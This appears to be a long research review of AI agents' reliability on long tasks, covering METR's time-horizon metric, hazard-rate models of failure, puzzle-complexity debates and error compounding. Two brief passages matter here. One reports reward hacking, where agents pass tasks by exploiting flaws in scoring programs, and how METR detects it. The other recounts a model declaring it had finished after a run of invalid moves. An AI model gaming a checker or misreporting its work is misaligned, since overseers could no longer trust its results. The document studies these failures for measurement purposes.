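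One likely reason is that a model can learn a short list of rules but needs to know a lot to predict what a shop's search will return. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this by letting agents act in a shop whose responses the model predicted, then replaying the same actions in the real shop. A GPT-4o agent's replayed actions succeeded 56% as often as the agent did when it worked directly in the real shop. When they supplied real search results at the start, the figure rose to nearly 100%.

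Predicting the result of an action is different from choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, so a small model that predicts a structured environment well may still act poorly in it. A trained model with seven billion parameters predicted ALFWorld's replies with 99.9% accuracy, yet the success rates of agents working in ALFWorld ranged from 8% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for GPT-5. Familiarity with the environment also made up for a large difference in general ability, since the trained model had thousands of examples from ALFWorld, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown three examples, predicted only 77% of replies correctly.

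### The claim that reasoning collapses

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made the stronger claim that reasoning stops helping beyond a certain complexity. They compared reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The models had to list every move without using tools, and a simulator checked the moves.

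The ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, where n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves). Near that point they also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them a solution algorithm did not help.

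Part of this pattern would appear even if reasoning were equally useful at every puzzle size. If reasoning always added 2 to the log-odds of success, it would raise a success rate of 95% to 99%, one of 27% to 73%, and one of 1% to 7%. The gain in percentage points is large only when the initial success rate is in the middle of the range. This doesn't explain why the ordinary versions sometimes won on small puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models often reached the right answer early on these puzzles and then went on exploring wrong ones.

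Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came mostly from the design of the test. He was plainly right that the river-crossing tests included puzzles with no solution, those with six or more pairs and three seats, and counted every attempt at them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later limited that test to fewer than six pairs. They point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

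Lawsen's second objection is about the length of the answers. At roughly ten tokens per move (a token is a word or part of a word), a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks. By his own calculation, the models failed well before they ran out of space. He argues that they were abbreviating their answers, and cites an output that included a note that the list would be cut short. Shojaee and colleagues reply that on eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. This reply is convincing, because abbreviating an answer would not explain an illegal move.

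In a run recorded in *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model with its reasoning mode off, made such a mistake while working on the puzzle with seven disks. After 22 correct moves, it placed disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It kept making invalid moves until move 63, the length of a solution for six disks, and then ended with a message that it had finished.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length objection. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached, so no single answer was long. It still began to struggle at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together had trouble from four disks onwards, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

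Longer puzzles give a model more chances to make an error, which explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. If a model solves 95% of five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles and its error rate per move stays the same, it should solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, but Shojaee and colleagues found almost no correct solutions in its reasoning on eight or more, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

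In his most important experiment, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, instead of listing all 32,767 moves themselves. They were very accurate, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably common in training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps itself. The models may have known the procedure without being able to carry it out reliably.

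The point at which performance collapses also depends on the model and the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river crossing with three pairs and two seats, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it easily. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web than the Tower of Hanoi, which would make them less familiar to models as well as harder to solve. Their experiments therefore measure the combined effect of complexity and distribution shift. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the eight-disk figure may not apply to newer ones.

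How much this weakness matters for an agent depends on its tools. An agent that can run code can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing Lawsen's program, so the length of the solution hardly matters. An agent that has to make each move through a website, or respond to a customer whose next request it can't predict, has no such shortcut and must keep track of the situation at every step.

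## Time horizon as a summary of the success curve

METR plots an agent's success rate against the time humans take to complete the tasks. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which this curve falls to a chosen level. This single number makes it easy to compare models from different years, but it leaves out how steeply the curve falls and how well human time predicts success.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

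For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from a second to about 30 hours.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single slow worker affects less than the ordinary average. For example, if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. If too few people succeeded at a task or nobody tried it, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026)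 reports that METR did this for 29% of the tasks.

METR first tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks, where it chooses a harness and fixes faults that would unfairly lower the score. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, up to a limit on time and tokens, and a program scores each run. For tasks that produce a number instead of a pass or a fail, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the pass mark on seven eight-hour research tasks was the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

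An agent can also pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the runs' scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × log2(h / t)))

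Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and s is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. METR chooses the h and s that make the observed results most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

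### The curve for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the model a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Other figures in the note imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and these two points determine the whole success curve.

The log-odds of success fall from ln 4, or 1.39, at 80% success to zero at 50%. Over that range, tasks lengthen from 70 to 720 minutes, which is log2(720/70), or 3.36 doublings. The log-odds therefore fall by 1.39/3.36, or 0.41, each time task length doubles.

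A four-hour task is 1.58 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds are 0.41 × 1.58, or 0.65, and its predicted success rate is 66%. A 24-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so its log-odds are −0.41 and its predicted success rate is 40%. The next table applies the same curve to the lengths of five example tasks from Kwa and colleagues.

| Human time | Example of a task this long | Predicted success |
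|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names | 99.7% |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 98% |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 93% |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 82% |
| 8 hours | Make a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast | 56% |

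The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. The eight-hour task is 480 times as long as the Wikipedia search, yet the model is still more likely than not to succeed at it. The model is highly reliable only on very short tasks, and the same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and the result would depend heavily on a few faulty tasks.

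Even the two published points depend on the shape of the curve. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures there make the whole fitted curve shallower. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. The slope rose to about 0.64, and the predicted success rate on a 24-hour task fell from 40% to just under 30%. Across all the reasonable curves METR tried, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

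This makes differences in slope between models hard to interpret. When METR first tested GPT-5 in August 2025, its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Four months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* inferred that the newer model's advantage was mainly on longer tasks. That follows if the estimated slopes, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.41 for Opus 4.5, are right. But METR later found that fitting a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen task families better than fitting separate slopes, and Nguyen and Fithian's own tests confirmed this. Much of the apparent difference in slope between the two models may therefore be noise.

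With a common slope, more capable models are just as sensitive to task length as less capable ones. Each doubling of length lowers every model's log-odds of success by the same amount. A more capable model can still have a much longer horizon, because its log-odds are higher at every length. The common slope's better predictions don't prove that all the slopes are equal, since 228 tasks may be too few to measure real differences between them.

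### What the number leaves out

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Serial labour is work that is hard to split up. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system can be one long task if each repair exposes another fault.

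An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's job for a day, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although both were growing at similar rates.

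The 50% is also an average across tasks of the stated length, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely among them. GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had had a 50% chance of success, six independent runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks. A particular two-hour task is therefore more likely to be one the agent almost always or almost never completes than one it completes about half the time, but the user does not know which kind it is.

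### The trend since 2019

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for any single step. A measure based on length suited that diagnosis. The measure also let METR put very old and very new models on one graph. The GPT-2 figure in this table comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the others are rounded values from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

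| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon grew about 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, both of which are no longer current. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months.

A trend line through many models gives a better estimate than two endpoints. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240 days). In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its suite and estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth appears faster in the later periods, but those estimates use fewer models and also depend on the task suite. With the older suite, the estimate for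 the period since 2024 was 109 days.

The choice between these figures greatly affects forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is 3.8 doublings short of a month. If each doubling takes 196 days, the trend would reach a month in early 2028, and if each takes 89 days, in January 2027. The starting point is just as uncertain, since Lee notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 196 days, the trend would reach a month in late 2028 if it started from 5 hours and in late 2026 if it started from 66.

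The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published its current account on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) pairs the time horizon with another capability measure, MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

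Longer tasks raise the limit of the measurement, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not continue beyond the old suite's 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly over some range of longer tasks, a small improvement in a model could double its time horizon several times within that range.

### How well human time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues averaged all the models' results on each task in the original suite and found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates between tasks. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate choosing a file name from a day of research. Success is harder to predict among tasks of similar length, where GPT-5 always completes some and always fails others. Kwa and colleagues also scored tasks on 16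 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

Nguyen and Fithian measured the leftover variation more directly by reanalysing the results of 26 models and comparing each model's runs on the same task. If human time and the model's horizon fully determined the chance of success, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Tasks therefore differ in ways that affect a model's chance of success but that human time doesn't capture.

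Nguyen and Fithian also estimate from the data how difficulty rises with human time, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Their statistical model gives each task its own difficulty, based partly on how all the AI models performed on it, and fits a flexible curve through those difficulties. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes them 4. When they predicted results on task families left out of the fit, the curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

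Equal proportional increases in the time horizon therefore don't represent equal improvements. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 was mostly within the flat region, so it probably took less improvement than the next tenfold rise, to almost 7 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't refer to human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's straight-line method seems to have measured ability on its tasks well but converted some of the results into hours incorrectly. The graph is therefore more trustworthy as a record of which models are stronger, and roughly by how much, than as a measure of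 how many minutes of human work a model from 2023 could do.

In some domains, the time a task takes a person may not measure its difficulty. In a 2025 comparison, METR found that models could answer questions about hour-long videos more than half the time, but doubted that a time horizon was appropriate there because longer videos weren't much harder for the models. A person needs an hour to watch an hour-long video whether the question about it is easy or hard.

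### Whose time counts

How long a task takes a person depends on their skill and how well they know the work. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real changes to METR's software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

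If the same ratios held across the suite, a horizon of 12 hours of contractor time would equal 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of maintainer time. An employer with experienced staff would need the shorter figures. METR says its times probably overstate how long experts would take, because the people it times have much less background than someone who does similar work every day. It recommends treating its times as those of a new hire or freelancer. Naam reports an estimate that a specialist in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers.

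The recorded times are noisy even for people without inside knowledge. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Estimates matter most for the longest tasks, because METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that last eight hours or more. The longest recorded times are also more likely to be overestimates, just as the highest scorers on an exam are more likely to have been lucky. METR's rough correction would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

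Failed attempts have the opposite effect. When someone works on a task for six hours without finishing, the task probably takes that person more than six hours, but METR's average ignores the attempt. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included these failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR's average leaves out many attempts, since only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded in the data behind the original paper.

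Critics have used such problems to dismiss the whole measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the results because METR timed too few people and drew them from an unrepresentative group of its staff's peers. This is a strong objection to any claim that a model can do a particular number of hours of human work, but a much weaker one to the doubling time. If METR's workers were all three times slower than typical professionals, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

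The doubling time would change if the error grew or shrank with task length, for instance because METR assigned stronger workers to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, Opus 4.6's horizon measured against the slower group would be 24 hours instead of 12. That would mean 8.5 doublings since GPT-4 instead of 7.5, and the average doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 4.1.

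## Why success falls as tasks get longer

An agent might fail more often at long tasks because it has more chances to make a mistake, or because a long task is more likely to include something it can't do at all. An agent that makes a mistake may well succeed on a second attempt, but one that lacks a skill will fail again. Both causes can produce the same curve of success against task length, so researchers also use repeated runs and artificial tasks in which they control every step.

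### A constant failure rate

In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest explanation, which is that agents fail at a constant rate, much as radioactive atoms decay. The argument runs as follows:

1. A task is a chain of smaller parts, and failing any one of them fails the task.
2. The chance of getting through a stretch of work depends only on how long it would take a person, not on how far the agent has already come.
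3. Each agent has a single failure rate, which applies to every task in the suite.

If so, the chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, the agent's half-life. This is the same thing as its 50% horizon, h, so the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and its 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of its 50% horizon.

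The formula fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 0.25, which is close to the formula's prediction of 0.32 given the noise in the data. The formula also explains why METR found the two horizons growing at the same pace, because halving the failure rate doubles every horizon.

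A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.6 much worse. Given the model's 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant rate would mean success on 79% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks, but METR's fitted curve gives 66% and 40%. The 50% horizon would also be about 3 times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas it is about 10 times as long.

Some of this gap comes from the way METR fits the curve. Removing Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks brings the ratio down to a little over 4. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also corrects for noise in the human times by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons change, and extrapolating back to zero noise. With that correction, the ratio was between 5 and 6 for each of four curves. Neither correction brings the ratio down to 3, so the constant-rate formula is probably too steep for this model.

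### A failure rate that declines

Hamilton (2026) dropped the second premise and let the failure rate change as the task goes on. He fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machines. In terms of the 50% horizon, it gives the chance of success as

2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls over time, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. When k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out.

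Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower failure rates overall, but their k was not consistently higher or lower. These results persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He puts the typical k for agents at about 0.6. The table compares the curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

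| Curve | Success at 4 hours | Success at 24 hours | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 79% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 70% | 35% | 6.6 |
| METR's logistic for Opus 4.6 | 66% | 40% | 10 |

METR's data don't show that either of the flatter curves fits better overall. Hamilton compared them on 14 language models, and each fitted better on seven. The choice of curve also has little effect on which models look strongest. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) ranked models on a set of mathematical programming problems using a constant-rate curve and a logistic one, and the two rankings were very similar.

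The choice of curve matters a great deal for reliability. Opus 4.6's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, would be about ten minutes under a constant failure rate and 19 seconds under METR's curve. According to Ord, the Weibull and logistic curves can give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

### Differences between tasks

Dropping the third premise instead can also explain the flatter curve. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but the rate differs between tasks. Its half-life is 2 hours on half of the tasks and 32 hours on the other half.

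| Task length | Success, 2-hour half-life | Success, 32-hour half-life | Average | Success if every half-life were 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 96% | 73% | 79% |
| 6 hours | 13% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 2% | 77% | 39% | 25% |
| 24 hours | Under 0.1% | 59% | 30% | 6% |

The average success rate falls slowly at longer lengths because nearly all the successes there are on tasks with lower failure rates. Fitting a Weibull curve to these averages would make the failure rate appear to decline during a task, even though it is constant on each one.

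GPT-5's results show differences of this kind. For tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, Ord's formula predicts a success rate of 63% on the shortest and 40% on the longest. But in METR's runs, GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time on about two-thirds of these tasks. The third premise is therefore false for GPT-5, whether or not the other two are true.

A good fit to Ord's formula would not show that errors build up during a task. Suppose an agent never makes mistakes on work it can do, but some kinds of work are beyond it, and each extra hour of a task has the same chance of requiring one of them. Its success rate would follow the formula exactly as tasks got longer, even though it would always solve or always fail any particular task.

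Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long. Because of this variation, Moss put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. METR staff replied that their own figure of 15 minutes already accounts for the hard tasks, because they fit their curve to all the tasks at each length. They also pointed out that some human completion times are guesses, and errors in the guesses look like differences in difficulty. Tasks of the same length do vary in difficulty, but probably by less than Moss estimated.

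### What repeated runs add

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success curve as flat as Opus 4.6's can arise whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises. Hamilton's fits therefore can't show that the failure rate falls within a task.

Repeated runs give better evidence of whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour version of a task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour version, because both require two hours of work without a failure. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four should then be a quarter of its ordinary horizon, the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding once. It would be shorter than a quarter if the failure rate fell during the task, and longer if the rate rose. The comparison works even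 if tasks have different failure rates, as long as the distribution of rates is the same at every length.

Zhao cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the four-success horizon was on average about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter, so this points to a rising rate. In his own analysis of METR's runs, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly declined, and he found evidence against a decline for the five strongest models in the older data. The newer data are less clear. When he kept only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

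The failure rate could rise with task length even if agents don't get worse as they go on, because a four-hour task may be more than twice as hard as a two-hour one from the first minute. Some results in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested ten models on tasks of four lengths, fit that explanation. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on the short tasks and 25% on the longest. Adding work after the first subtask shouldn't make that subtask harder to complete, though the first subtask may itself have been longer in the longer tasks. To settle the question, researchers would need to run the same task many times at several lengths, which METR's suite doesn't allow.

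*Beyond pass@1* found that, as tasks got longer, some models' success fell faster than a constant failure rate would predict and others' fell more slowly, though it presents its results as evidence of a faster fall. Qwen3 30B dropped from 75.8% on short tasks to 22.2% on tasks about four times as long, when a constant rate predicts 33%. The average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, whereas a constant rate predicts that a model starting at that average would fall to 34%.

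### Accuracy per step

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Its chance of success falls to 50% at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 7 steps at 90% per-step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves, so they also tested what happens in practice.

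One experiment tested how well models carry out steps, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, even without writing out any reasoning. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. This implies an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, so its accuracy must have fallen after the first turn.

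In tests by Sinha and colleagues, larger models in the same family lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, although they performed almost the same on the first turn. Models could look up numbers and add them almost perfectly when each skill was tested separately. Their errors came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy might slip because the conversation has grown long, or because the model's earlier mistakes, still in its context, lead it to make more. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues filled in the model's first 99 answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

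When the history was correct, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Accuracy at turn 100 improved with model size, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect. But when the history contained errors, accuracy fell for all the models that answered without reasoning, even the largest, and it fell further as the share of errors rose.

Reasoning before answering stopped earlier mistakes from lowering the later accuracy of Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, or because their reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers. Hiding old turns from models that didn't reason also helped, while asking models to recheck their work gave mixed results.

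Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. Among models that used it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 models, so the differences between them matter more here than the totals.

Earlier mistakes can't explain a model's first mistake, so their effect on later turns doesn't change the success rate when a single error ruins the task, as in a sum that has to be right at every turn. That effect matters when an agent could otherwise notice a mistake and recover, as in much programming. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% involved something similar, such as an agent endlessly rewording a failed search, though they admit that such judgements are subjective.

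Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested a remedy in a counting task. A wrong count in the model's own history persisted until someone stated the correct one. Serval saw no further counting errors when the correct count was stated before every message, but stating it once didn't reliably work. The correct count came from outside the model, so an agent doing real work would need a reliable record of its progress, such as a file that a program updates.

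Agents also fail at long tasks by stopping early. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), five models completed an average of 90.4% of goals on the smallest workloads and 46.8% on the largest. As the workload grew, more of the failed runs ended with most of the goals unmet and more than half of the permitted tool calls unused. An operator could prevent some of these failures by having the harness check for unfinished goals before it accepts a final answer, but this would not help an agent that makes a mistake partway through the task.

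### Random and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is random. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has a consistent error, or bias. One that picks a different answer each time has a random error, or variance. They split the total as

error = bias² + variance

and measured the random share, which is variance divided by total error. If an agent passes a test on 30% of its runs, for example, its error is 0.7, made up of 0.49 from bias and 0.21 from variance, so the random share is 30%.

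Hägele and colleagues ran several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, at least 30 times on each of a range of science questions, software repairs and safety questions. The random share of error was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning and repairs that took more actions. Those tasks are also harder, so they compared runs on the same question. Runs of above-median length had a larger random share of error than shorter ones, with almost the same accuracy. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the link, but the comparison can't show whether long reasoning causes scattered answers or the model's uncertainty causes both.

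This seems to conflict with METR's results for GPT-5. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always failed a third and had mixed results on another third, so at most 17% of its error was random. The results differ largely because the two studies measured randomness differently. Hägele and colleagues scored each software repair by which of its tests passed. An agent that fails every time but fails different tests on each run is partly random by their measure and perfectly consistent by METR's.

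In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. The share of error that was random also fell on easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose, because consistent error (bias) shrank faster than random error (variance). The trend on the hardest questions is noisy, and the largest model had only 32 billion parameters. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step, and these showed the same pattern. The larger ones learned the right target faster than they learned to follow a long path to it.

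Averaging many answers reduces random errors. When Hägele and colleagues combined answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number combined, and bias stayed the same. Agents often can't use this method because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Its evidence supports this only for tasks with a clear target that training rewards correctly. The paper acknowledges that consistent errors could dominate if the training goal is wrong.

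### What the explanations imply for stronger models

All of these explanations allow the 50% horizon to keep growing, but they differ on how soon reliability follows. If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by 1.6 doublings. That is about eight months at the pace from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, which was one doubling every 4.7 months. If the tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons is typical, the lag is 3.3 doublings, or nearly 16 months. Hamilton's results suggest that greater capability alone won't shorten the lag, because stronger models had lower failure rates but the same shape of curve. METR's finding that one shared slope predicts best also suggests this.

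If success depends mostly on differences between tasks, a stronger model will improve mainly by always solving tasks that a weaker one always fails. Retrying will help little on the tasks it still fails, and buyers will learn more from running the agent a few times on each of their own tasks than from any average success rate. GPT-5's results fit this explanation best.

If slips are the main cause of failure, larger models should keep completing more steps, though short tests will barely show the improvement. Part of the gain from reasoning can only happen once, because a model that already ignores its earlier mistakes can't learn to do so again. The Hot Mess results suggest that on the hardest tasks, a stronger model will fail less often but its failures will be no easier to predict, so an operator would still need to check its work before any action that can't be undone.

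## Robustness when the same task is changed

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a task's wording, tools or environment that leaves the goal the same, such as renaming the exchange tool in the Rossi task. Researchers use perturbations to measure the robustness gap separately from the effect of complexity. If an agent fails only when the tool is renamed, it probably depended on the original name.

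Many perturbations also make the task slightly harder. For example, an agent has to ask for information that is missing from the request or repeat a call when a tool fails. Rewording a request or renaming a tool is a purer test of robustness because neither adds steps.

### Three ways to measure the gap

Suppose a change to a task lowers a weak model's success rate from 20% to 14% and a strong model's from 80% to 68%. The weak model is more robust if we measure the drop in percentage points, since it loses 6 points and the strong model loses 12. But the strong model is more robust if we measure the drop relative to the original success rate, since it loses 15% of that rate and the weak model loses 30%.

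| Measure | Weak model | Strong model | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 6 | 12 | Weak |
| Share of successes lost | 30% | 15% | Strong |
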